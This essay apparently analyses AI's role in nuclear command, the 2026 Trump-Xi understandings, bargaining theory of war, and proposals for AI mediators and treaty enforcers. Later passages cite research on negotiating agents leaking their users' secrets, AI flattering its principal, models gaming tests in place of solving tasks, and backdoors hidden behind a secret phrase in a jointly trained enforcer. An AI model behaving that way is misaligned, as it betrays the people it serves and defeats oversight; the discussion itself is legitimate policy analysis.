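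Britain, France and the United States gave one reason for voting no, which was that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They have a point, because the resolution mentions possible benefits for verifying disarmament but not the possibility that better software could expose a false alarm. Other governments had the same complaint but voted differently. Australia wanted more about the opportunities and voted yes, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also voted yes, though it thought the text might exaggerate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident, while Japan abstained.

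The complaint therefore cannot be the whole explanation. On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, and neither France nor Britain opposed it or abstained. France and Britain probably object to states without nuclear weapons making rules for those that have them. The United States opposed both resolutions, though it had supported a text similar to the broader one the year before. It warned that the broader resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" for AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

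Russia gave a fuller explanation, telling the committee that states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to different interpretations. It also argued that governments should discuss AI alongside other strategic stability issues, mainly among nuclear-armed states. Russia is right about the definitions, since the six-minute case passes one test of human control and fails another. But the resolution calls on states to develop "common understandings", which could lead to a shared definition, and the nuclear powers' own forum has achieved little on arms control. Russia also has more to lose from a clear definition than most states, because it inherited Perimeter and has made no public promise of human control.

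India abstained, but it told the committee that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It also said that AI might improve nuclear command systems and that nobody should stigmatize a whole technology (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). At the same meeting, Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in an effort to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back".

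The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026. Mennesson and Harjani see the resolution as a platform for further talks. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, gives a less hopeful view, citing great-power rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. That divide was visible on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of such weapons. No nuclear power attended, according to Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

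### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi made more progress with each other than at the UN. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These are confidence-building measures, which are meant to prevent misunderstandings but do not limit arms.

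Public descriptions of the channel differ. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up exchange planned for November. A channel for incidents requires more than a dialogue does, because someone with authority must be available to answer at any hour and both sides must agree on what counts as an incident. That might include an AI company losing control of a program, a naval drone ramming a ship, or both.

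The November understanding is vaguer. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. The report cites no published text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin published in Shenzhen does not mention AI.

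Bessent's own versions also differ. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no major operation should start without a human. Under the second version, a general could order an attack and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024. But Bessent's account is broader than the 2024 affirmation because it covers conventional operations as well as a nuclear attack, which is surely a "major military action". If the two militaries applied it to strikes on radars, satellites and submarines, it could reduce the danger of entanglement.

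### Proposals that go further than a pledge

A technical firebreak is a gap in the system that software cannot cross. Engineers could build one between the warning computers and the launch crews, for instance by requiring a person to read an order from one machine and type it into another. This would stop a faulty program from sending a launch order, but it would not have helped the president in the example, who gave the order willingly.

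It would help more if the warning centre kept one kind of evidence, such as the radar tracks, free of machine learning, and officers showed it to the president separately. Someone would then notice if the radar tracks conflicted with the program's output. Independent data exposed the false alarm of 1979 in much the same way. A government can do this without a treaty, and it gains from doing so even if its rivals do not do the same. The drawbacks are some loss of speed and the expense of maintaining a second system.

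Horowitz's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents needs a partner. Governments could use the September channel to report that a drone had malfunctioned before the other side retaliated. But a government might stay silent if the accident had worked in its favour, as the models did in Payne's games, or might not be believed if it reported the accident. Regular reports of minor accidents in peacetime would help governments believe each other, because each side could check the other's reports against its own sensor data.

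States could also report on the AI in their nuclear command systems. A useful report would list the tasks that involve machine learning, whether the results reach the national leadership, and who can override them, but it would not have to include any code. Even a partial report might correct a rival's mistaken belief that a state had wired its warning satellites to its missiles. But the rival would have to believe the report, and secrecy would be a large obstacle. In the same UN debate, China rejected uniform standards of nuclear transparency and said that each country should decide what to disclose.

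The 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much such measures might reduce risk. Multiplying the median expert estimates of each policy's effect and its chance of adoption gives an expected reduction in risk of 4 percent for the joint AI assessment and moratorium, and 3.75 percent for the crisis communications network. The superforecasters' estimates give 0.6 percent for the AI measure and 1.5 percent for the network. These calculations are crude because they combine median guesses, but they suggest that September's promise on military communications deserves at least as much attention as the one on AI.

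### Whether a promise nobody can check is worth having

Critics of these pledges point out that no outsider could tell whether a government was keeping them. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they don't show whether a person or a program approves a launch. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret computers in the world, and engineers could change the software after they left. Checking by machine may eventually help with some of this. Under the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, which also had no inspectors, each captain could see whether the other ship was breaking the rules.

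The pledges may still affect the governments that make them. An officer who opposes connecting a warning program to the launch system can cite the president's public commitment, and a contractor who wants to sell such a connection has to explain why the commitment doesn't rule it out. The subject also gives diplomats something to discuss. Mexico's resolution did not persuade the nuclear powers, but the vote led three of them to repeat their promise and India to state its position for the record.

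There is less evidence that a pledge has changed what any military has built. The United States, Britain, France and China may have promised not to do something they never wanted to do. Russia and North Korea, which seem more interested in automation, have promised the least. A pledge from either would matter more than another from the United States, but it would be much harder to believe.

There is therefore a benefit to doctrine, but it is probably small and depends on more precise wording. A promise that a person will make the launch decision after an attack has begun, with access to at least one source of evidence that no AI has processed, would still be impossible to verify. But it would give planning staff an instruction to follow, which "human control" does not.

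### AI as a way back to nuclear cooperation

Perry World House argues that AI offers the nuclear powers a way to resume cooperation. This is plausible partly because the older routes, arms treaties and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences, are blocked. Talks about AI also avoid the question of how many warheads each country may have. Biden and Trump, who disagreed about almost everything else, each reached some agreement with Xi on AI.

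Vague statements have sometimes come before serious treaties. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won, and two years later they signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. The statement may have helped, but the Soviet economy was also failing, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons.

Competition between the great powers over AI is now the obstacle to agreement. Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard for them to act together. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the split in its headline. Russia insists on treating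 AI as part of strategic stability, which would revive all the old disputes about missile defence and conventional forces. Leaders also risk settling for easy statements about AI without addressing the arsenals.

Cooperation on AI seems more likely to improve communication between Washington and Beijing than to limit anyone's weapons. A working line between the two militaries could be useful in any crisis, whether or not AI caused it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). According to AsiaOne's report, they are expected to finish work on a set of tariff cuts there.

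## Why states fight, and whether better information would stop them

A crisis line can help two governments avoid a war, but it does not resolve the dispute behind it. Whether AI could keep more disputes from turning violent depends on why states fight. War costs both sides lives and money, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement it eventually produces. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war and says that many explanations miss it. A government may have thought a war was worth the cost, but that does not explain why it could not negotiate the same gains without fighting.

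### The bargaining range

Suppose Arland and Belmark, two invented countries, claim the same territory and could divide it in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. Arland has a 60 percent chance of winning, and each country would suffer losses worth a tenth of the territory.

If Arland fights, it can expect 0.6 of the territory minus war losses worth 0.1, or 0.5. It should accept any settlement that gives it more than 0.5. Belmark can expect 0.4 minus 0.1, or 0.3, so it should accept any settlement that gives it more than 0.3 and Arland less than 0.7. Every division that gives Arland between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both countries than war.

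If p is Arland's chance of winning, and a and b are the costs of war to Arland and Belmark, both countries prefer peace when Arland's share x satisfies

p − a < x < p + b.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The range depends on each country's chance of winning, not on what is fair, so a country that would probably win gets most of the territory without fighting.

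Fearon's result requires that there is a true chance of victory, even if nobody knows it. It also requires that leaders would rather have half the territory for certain than an even chance of all or nothing, and that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over.

### How the range disappears

Some stakes are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 began with a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. Fearon doubts that this problem explains many wars, because governments can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done for construction contracts. When leaders cannot find such a compromise, the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the nature of the stakes.

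A deal can also fail because one side can't be trusted to keep it later, especially if that side is growing stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers this commitment problem the more serious one in a race for advanced AI. The problem can arise even when both governments agree on every fact, so better information alone would not solve it.

Leaders may also gain from a war that harms their country. Fearon leaves such leaders out of his model, though he thinks they matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a war would save the career of Arland's president, so he values fighting at 0.15 more than its expected result. His cost a is then −0.15, and he will demand at least 0.75 of the territory, but Belmark will give up at most 0.7. The same arithmetic applies to a government that values the fight itself for reasons of honour or ideology. *The Puzzle of War* adds irrational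 leaders to the list of causes.

A forecast would do little to restrain such a president, who could believe it and still attack. A reader's comment on *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay from a summer research project at Stanford, describes a dictator who starts a war to silence dissent and may tighten his grip on power even if he loses. The essay suggests that cheap forecasts could help citizens hold such leaders to account, but that leaders could also use the technology to manipulate them.

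The remaining explanation is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Suppose Arland thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, while Belmark puts Arland's chance at 50 percent. Arland now demands at least 0.7, and Belmark will yield at most 0.6. No deal is acceptable to both, because the gap between their estimates (0.3) is larger than the total cost of the war (0.2).

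The two governments could close the gap by sharing what they know, but each also wants the best possible terms. A weak government has reason to exaggerate its strength, and a strong one may want to hide a weapon it hopes to use. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing, so the Germans learned little from it. A government can make a warning more believable by doing something it would be unlikely to do if it were bluffing, such as mobilizing its army, but that brings war closer.

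### The case for a shared forecaster

Suppose that Arland and Belmark both gave their weapons tests, readiness reports and war plans to an AI system they trusted, and that the system reported only Arland's chance of winning. If that chance was 65 percent, Arland would settle for anything above 0.55 and Belmark would yield up to 0.75. They would have a bargaining range again without either seeing the other's files.

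Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes something similar for negotiations. Each side would brief an AI delegate, and the delegates would negotiate through a neutral AI mediator that could receive secrets from both without passing them on. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, explain how such an intermediary might work. In their opening example, two millionaires want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a question and a list of permitted answers, such as "first" and "second". The model reads both figures, gives one of the permitted answers and keeps no record. Cryptographers can already solve this problem without AI, but their methods cannot answer a question as messy as who would win a war.

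Some evidence suggests that transparency helps. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* cites a 2021 study by Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, which found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to get into disputes with many casualties. Satellites reveal an opponent's forces and make surprise attacks harder. But the countries that own them are also unusually rich and powerful, so the satellites may not be the cause. The essay gives another reason for coming to doubt the argument, which is that governments can respond to better prediction by finding new ways to be unpredictable.

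Gartzke had earlier described a limit on forecasting war in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). He argued that private information and commitment problems make war possible but do not determine when it happens. He compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If both governments could see from shared information that their bargaining was about to fail, they would change their offers, so the wars that still happened would come mostly from what neither they nor the forecaster had foreseen.

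### Whether rivals would trust the same machine

Shumailov and colleagues say a trusted intermediary must retain no information between uses, pass information only along agreed paths, and let everyone check that the right model is running. All parties must also agree on the model and on who hosts it. To show what full assurance would take, they imagine a model built into a chip that runs inside a metal cage to block radio signals. Inspectors would X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints. Existing secure hardware provides only part of this assurance. Even a finished system would offer weaker guarantees than cryptography, because its safety would depend on how a model behaves rather than on a mathematical proof.

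Choosing a model is also difficult. If its code and weights are public, both governments can inspect it, but each can also practise fooling it in private. If they are secret, at least one government has to trust someone else's account of what the model contains. The United States and China would each be unlikely to give their war plans to a model built by the other.

Each government would more likely build its own forecaster, as *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* warns. Arland and Belmark would each train theirs on their own secrets and their own officers' assumptions. The estimates of 80 and 50 percent might not change, and each government might be surer of its own because a computer had produced it. A president who wanted to hear 80 percent might also choose a system that produced that number. Forethought says that nobody has yet solved how to get AI to serve a person's real interests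 instead of flattering them.

AI agents can also leak the secrets of the people they represent. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that acted for a client against someone with opposing interests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget while negotiating a rental, and it changed its financial advice in response to invented endorsements. In *MAGPIE* (2025), the much older GPT-4 fully or partly leaked 56 percent of its private information while negotiating, even with explicit privacy instructions. Leakage also depends heavily on the surrounding software. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared eight frameworks for connecting AI agents and measured unauthorized leakage of between 0.3 and 43 percent.

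These were ordinary commercial agents that could write anything, and an intermediary that could only output a number would leak much less. Huang and colleagues also used training to cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in two small models. But military secrets require a far higher standard. If an intermediary had a 0.3 percent chance of leaking each of 500 secrets, it would have a 78 percent chance of leaking at least one. Forethought admits that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet.

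### Whether they would tell it the truth

Even a perfectly secure intermediary needs honest information from governments that might gain by lying to it. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that a mediator with no information of its own and no power to enforce anything can make war less likely, but only if it conceals some of what it learns and sometimes gives up.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) turned this theory into a game. Two players divide 100 points, but if they fight, only 70 remain. Each player has an even chance of being strong or weak and knows only their own type. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, while two players of the same type get 35 each. A strong player who doesn't know the opponent's type can expect 52.5 points from a war, so they will refuse an equal split, which gives them 50.

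A computer mediator asks both players in confidence how strong they are, and then follows rules that both of them know:

- If both say they are weak, it proposes 50 points each.
- If only one claims to be strong, it proposes 70 for that player and 30 for the other in five cases out of eight, and 50 each in the rest.
- If both claim to be strong, it proposes 50 each half the time. Otherwise it gives up and they fight.

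A strong player who is offered 50 points cannot tell whether the opponent is strong or weak. If everyone has been honest, the chance that the opponent is weak is three in seven, so a war would be worth an average of 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 points, and the player has nothing to gain by fighting. If the mediator had revealed that the opponent was weak, the player would have fought for the 70 points.

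If the mediator never gave up, a weak player could expect about 56 points by claiming to be strong and 44 by telling the truth. The risk that the mediator will give up and war will follow reduces the expected reward for lying to 44, so weak players gain nothing by it. With honest players, the mediator would achieve peace seven times out of eight.

Casella and colleagues ran 12 sessions with 12 people each, mostly students. Weak players admitted their weakness 57 percent of the time to the computer mediator, compared with 31 percent when they wrote directly to their opponents. In a version with fewer strong players, the figures were 64 and 30 percent. Yet peace was no more frequent with the mediator. Even a little lying can upset the scheme, because if some weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who is offered 50 points is more likely to be facing a weak opponent and should fight.

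Governments have more time and better analysts than students do, and might behave more as the theory predicts. A machine mediator might also be more reliable than a diplomat at ending talks as promised. But it is hard to imagine anyone building such a mediator for nuclear powers, because it would sometimes have to end talks while an agreement was still possible.

An AI that read military files directly would depend less on what governments chose to say, though governments could still doctor or withhold files. Forethought hopes to make lying to a mediator rarely worthwhile, but does not expect to remove the incentive altogether.

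### What the forecast gives away

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how private information can lead to war. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. During 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the tsar refused to make real concessions to a country he considered much weaker. The historians Fearon cites say that neither government wanted war for its own sake. Suppose Russia put its chance of winning at 90 percent, Japan put its own at 50 percent, and war would have done each side damage worth a tenth of what was at stake. Russia would then have demanded at least 80 percent of the stakes and Japan would have yielded at most 60 percent, so they could not have agreed on a settlement.

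Japan had better information than Russia. Its spies had given it a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. It could not just tell the Russians how strong it was, because they had no reason to believe it. It also could not prove the point by explaining its plans, because Russia would then have prepared for them. Japan began the war in February 1904 with a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur and won the following year.

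An AI trained on published opinion would probably have repeated the Europeans' mistake. An AI with access to the Japanese files could have corrected it, but only by revealing something Russia did not know. If Russia's estimated chance of winning had dropped from 90 to 50 percent after Japan handed over its files, Russian officers would have known that Japan was hiding something and started looking for it.

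Some military secrets lose more of their value than others when they are revealed. A large army is little weaker after a rival has counted it, but a planned surprise attack or a hidden flaw in the enemy's network may be worthless once the enemy starts looking for it. Governments would therefore be most willing to share the information that their rivals could most easily get by other means.

Private information was probably not the only cause of the Russo-Japanese War in 1904. Japan's chief of staff made an immediate attack a condition, which suggests that he expected Japan's chances to get worse. A shared forecast might have shown both governments that Japan's chances were best if it attacked right away.

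*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some conflicts a defender does worse with a well-informed, helpful AI than with none, unless the AI can commit in advance to staying silent. This could happen if the AI announced the defender's strength whenever doing so would deter an attack, because an attacker who heard nothing would then conclude that the defender was weak.

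### Whether a forecast of victory would encourage attack

If a trusted forecast put Arland's chance of winning at 90 percent, the bargaining range would run from 0.8 to 1. Arland would demand nearly everything, and Belmark would do better to give in than to fight. In the model, a clear forecast of victory therefore leads to extortion rather than war, which gives Belmark good reason not to share its files.

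War becomes likely again if whoever attacks first gains a large advantage. Suppose Arland would win 75 percent of the time if it attacked and 45 percent if it was attacked. After subtracting the costs of war, Arland could expect 0.65 from striking first, so it would accept no less in a deal. Belmark could expect 0.45 from striking first, so it would let Arland have no more than 0.55. No deal would hold, even if both countries believed the same accurate forecast. Fearon thinks the advantage of striking first is rarely this large, and that it usually just narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve.

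Who sees the forecast also matters. Suppose Belmark's chance of winning is equally likely to be 20 or 60 percent, and an AI study could show which. War still leaves each side worse off by 0.1, and Arland makes a single offer, which Belmark must accept or go to war.

| Who sees the study | What Arland offers Belmark | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 0% |
| Belmark only | 0.1 | 50% |
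| Both | 0.1 if Belmark is weak, 0.5 if it is strong | 0% |

If only Belmark sees the study, Arland can guarantee peace by offering 0.5, which leaves it with 0.5. But Arland expects more from offering 0.1. It keeps 0.9 if Belmark is weak and gets a war worth 0.3 if Belmark is strong, for an average of 0.6. Arland therefore makes the lower offer, and the study raises the chance of war from zero to one half because only one side could see it.

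Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, analyse a richer version in which Arland's counterpart does not know whether its rival has done the study. When learning is very expensive, nobody does it and peace holds. The risk of war is highest when the cost is moderate, and somewhat lower when learning is cheap. If AI gradually made it cheaper for governments to assess their own strength in secret, the risk of war could therefore rise before it fell.

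### Strength and resolve between nuclear powers

In an all-out war between nuclear powers, each side would lose far more than almost any territory is worth. If each side's losses would be five times the territory's value, the bargaining range runs from −4.4 to 5.6 and includes every possible division. Disagreement about who would win cannot close a range that wide. Estimates of military strength still matter if leaders expect a war, such as one over Taiwan, to stay conventional. But in a nuclear crisis, each side mainly needs to know how much risk the other will accept before backing down.

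This resolve would be much harder for an AI system to assess than military strength. Satellites can count ships, but no file records what a president would do in a severe crisis, and the president may not know either. Hörner and colleagues also note that in a related model, confidential mediation had no advantage when each side's secret was its cost of war rather than its chance of winning. An AI intermediary might therefore be least useful for the kind of secret that matters most between nuclear powers.

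Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, suggest that better information about a state's own stakes could also help. In their model, two rivals escalate until one concedes or a disaster strikes at random, much as in Schelling's account of threats that leave something to chance. Each has only a rough idea of what winning would be worth to it. If both come to judge their own stakes more accurately, without valuing them more highly on average, some governments will discover they care less than they thought and concede sooner, while others will hold out longer. The confrontation ends as soon as either side gives in, so the earlier concessions have the larger effect and peace becomes more likely.

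An AI adviser could help a leader work out how much a disputed island was worth, and the rivals would not need to share a machine, trust each other or disclose any secrets. But the clearest result applies to two sides that start out in the same position and both become better informed. If they start out unequal, better information for only one of them can make peace less likely. Sorokin and Winter also find that higher stakes make both sides hold out longer and disaster more likely, so an adviser that persuaded a president to treat the island as vital would do harm.

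## Whether AI could enforce agreements between rival powers

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses Britain's position in August 1939 to show that poor information cannot explain every war. The British government understood Adolf Hitler's aims better than it had a year earlier, and this made war more likely. Days before the fighting began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, because fighters usually learn within a few years what the other side can do. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

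Rival powers may fail to reach agreements because of the commitment problem, in which one side cannot count on the other to keep a deal. An AI system that could punish whoever broke the deal might solve this problem.

### How a shift in power ruins a deal

Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can rely on the other's promise. Among states, he thinks the problem more often takes the form of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it is still strong because it fears the terms it would have to accept later. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way.

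Suppose two countries, Arland and Belmark, have to divide the income from a territory in each of three periods. Whoever wins a war takes all of the income from then on. Arland has a 0.7 chance of winning now, but Belmark is growing faster, and from the second period Arland's chance will be only 0.4. A war costs each country 0.1 of the income in every period.

If Arland attacks now, it can expect 0.6 in each period, or 1.8 in all. If it waits, Belmark will know in the second period that Arland could get only 0.3 by fighting, and will offer no more than that. Belmark can promise today to be more generous, but it will have an incentive to break the promise later. Even if Belmark gives Arland everything in the first period, Arland's total is only 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, so Arland attacks.

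Both countries would do better if someone could hold Belmark to a fixed division that gave Arland 0.65 in every period.

| Outcome | Arland's total | Belmark's total |
|---|---|---|
| Arland attacks now | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Peace without binding promises | at most 1.6 | at least 1.4 |
| Enforced share of 0.65 for Arland | 1.95 | 1.05 |

Belmark would like the second outcome best, but it can't have it, because Arland would attack first.

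The result depends partly on which side bargains better in later periods. If Arland could keep all the gains from peace, it would receive 0.5 in each of the second and third periods, for a total of 2, and it would wait. In a dispute lasting six periods, however, it would attack at once, because attacking would be worth 3.6 and waiting at most 3.5. Powell's general condition is that war follows if power shifts by more than peace saves, provided that both sides care enough about the future. This example meets the condition because the amount Belmark could get by fighting rises from 0.2 to 0.5 a period, a shift of 0.3, while peace saves only 0.2.

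The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If Arland's chance of winning fell to 0.55 in the second period and reached 0.4 only in the third, Belmark would have to treat Arland better in the meantime. Arland could then get 1.9 by waiting, so it would not attack.

Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up a mountain range may have to give up more later because its defenses are weaker. Disputes over advanced computer chips could raise the same difficulty.

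### The case for an AI enforcer

The essay *Freeing Thucydides*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, proposes AI as the missing sheriff. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. The essay, which credits the basic idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, calls itself speculative. Its argument has five premises:

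1. Rivals almost always prefer some settlement to war, and they often fight because nobody can enforce it.
2. Advanced AIs could work out the terms of such settlements.
3. Governments could learn enough about an AI to be confident that it would apply the terms.
4. An AI in control of weapons could enforce them more reliably, and for longer, than any human institution.
5. Leaders would accept this, because AI would already be running much of their armies and economies, and because the alternative might be war or hopeless inferiority within months.

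The first premise is standard theory, and the second is also fairly safe. Any fixed share between 0.6 and 0.8 for Arland would be better than war for both countries, so the terms are easy to find, and an AI could presumably handle a real dispute with many more issues. The essay makes an exception for a government that values its enemy's losses for their own sake, since it would count some of the damage of war as a benefit. The other three premises are much more doubtful.

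### Whether governments could know what it would do

The essay concedes that reading a model's weights, the numbers set in training, does not reveal how the model will behave. It suggests that rivals could train the enforcing model together, inspect each other's models, and keep the weights in joint custody so that neither could change them alone.

Inspectors could also test the AI enforcer. If it responded correctly to 1,000 simulated treaty violations, that would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above about 0.3 percent, and only in cases like the simulated ones. Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a model can learn a goal that matches its designers' intentions in training but departs from them in a new environment. The enforcer's first real case of a nuclear power breaking a treaty would certainly be new. In *The Artificial General Intelligence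 Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that AI systems sometimes produce what they predict people will accept as a solution to a coding problem instead of solving it. An enforcer might likewise learn to pass inspections without learning to enforce the treaty.

A hidden loyalty would be even harder to find. During joint training, one government might plant a backdoor that made the model behave impartially until it received a secret phrase. No test would expose the backdoor unless it included that phrase. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could corrupt American training runs, or merely claim that it had, and leave the United States unable to trust its own models for military work. Someone who wanted to wreck a treaty could also falsely claim to have corrupted the AI that enforced it.

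But rivals can still reach a deal when they have some doubt that it will be kept. Suppose Belmark might get away with breaking the agreement after the first period, which would leave Arland with 0.65 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.25. Arland would still prefer the deal to war as long as the chance of this was below about 21 percent. If Belmark offered 0.75 a period instead of 0.65, Arland could tolerate a chance of up to 50 percent. The essay is right that verification only has to be good enough, and a rising state can make up for its rival's doubts by offering better terms. However, the example assumes that Arland keeps its army. If Arland had given up its weapons as part of the deal, Belmark might leave it with nothing.

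Delaney mentions a way to bind a state without a shared machine. The United States could write rules for its models that forbid them to help it overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a new model without this safeguard. China would have to be sure that the rules applied to every powerful American model, including secret ones. Delaney doubts that the United States would restrict itself this much.

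### Who would hold the weapons

An enforcer has to make cheating unprofitable. Belmark could break the deal in the second period and raise its share from 0.35 to 0.7, gaining 0.7 over two periods. An enforcer that caught 80 percent of violations would need to impose a penalty worth more than 0.875 of a period's income. It is hard to see how anyone could take that much from a nuclear power by force. The two countries could defy an AI that had few weapons, and giving it more weapons than both of them combined would allow it to conquer them.

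Goldstein sees the same commitment problem in wars between AIs and people. As an AI grows more powerful, a bargain it accepted earlier may no longer suit it. Goldstein proposes capping AI capabilities. But a capped AI enforcer would have to police governments whose own AI systems kept improving, unless the cap applied to those systems too.

The off switch poses a similar difficulty. If either government could shut the enforcer down, it would do so just before breaking the agreement. If neither could, nobody could stop a malfunction. The governments might require both to agree to a shutdown, which would deal with errors that both recognized, but a government that benefited from an error would refuse.

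The agreement might instead rely on collateral, which would not require a robot army. Each country could deposit money or other assets, and the AI would release a violator's deposit to the injured party. But the deposits would have to be very large, and the country where they were held could seize them.

*Freeing Thucydides* points to the American states, which gave control of force to a federal government, and to the members of the European Union, which gave up parts of their sovereignty. These are weak precedents. Eleven American states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and the Union had to fight a civil war to bring them back. The members of the European Union kept their armies, and Britain has since left. Handing nuclear weapons to an AI would also break the promises that the United States, Britain, France and China have made to keep them under human control.

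The essay predicts that leaders will come to trust AI as they depend on it for ordinary military work. But a general may well trust a program that plans fuel deliveries for their own side and still not trust a shared enforcer, which would have standing orders to attack the general's country in certain circumstances. Leaders might still accept one out of fear. A government that expected to be helpless within a year could rationally accept an enforcer it only half trusted.

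### Mistakes and permanent settlements

If an AI enforcer checked for violations once a month and wrongly reported one in every 1,000 checks, the chance of at least one false accusation over 30 years would be about 30 percent. If it punished violations by force, the mistake could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent. People could review each accusation before the AI acted, but a government could then delay the review or refuse to accept the result, so making the AI easier to correct would weaken its ability to enforce the agreement.

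An AI that enforced agreements perfectly might be worse than one that sometimes failed. According to the essay, small agreements are likely to grow quickly into a general settlement that everyone would prefer to make permanent, though its terms would favour whoever held power at the time. If the AIs were loyal to leaders instead of countries, the leaders of the great powers could take what they wanted from everyone else and keep it indefinitely. Old age, coups and foreign rivals have so far limited dictators' power, and a treaty enforced by AI could remove at least the threat from foreign rivals. One reader of the essay is more hopeful, and argues that deals would weaken the competitive pressures most likely to lead to a bad future.

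Solving the commitment problem does not require a permanent settlement, however. Suppose the agreement gave Arland 0.8 in the first two periods and then expired. Arland would get 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.9, still more than it would get by attacking, and Belmark would get 1.1, slightly more than under the fixed share of 0.65. A temporary agreement can keep the peace between two rivals during a dangerous shift in power if the rising one concedes more at the start. Later generations could then change the terms, but they could also fight over them.

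### AI progress as a reason to attack

Another reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objects that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing will become intolerable and "the situation ends in fire". Powell's mechanism supports the objection, because rapid AI progress might produce the large, rapid shifts in power it describes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* therefore argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks).

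The best-known account of this danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates and defends it. If a country fully automated AI research, each generation of AI systems could design a better one, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. That country might then develop weapons whose use even a nuclear arsenal could not deter. Rivals would have no reason to trust its assurances, so they would try to stop the project first.

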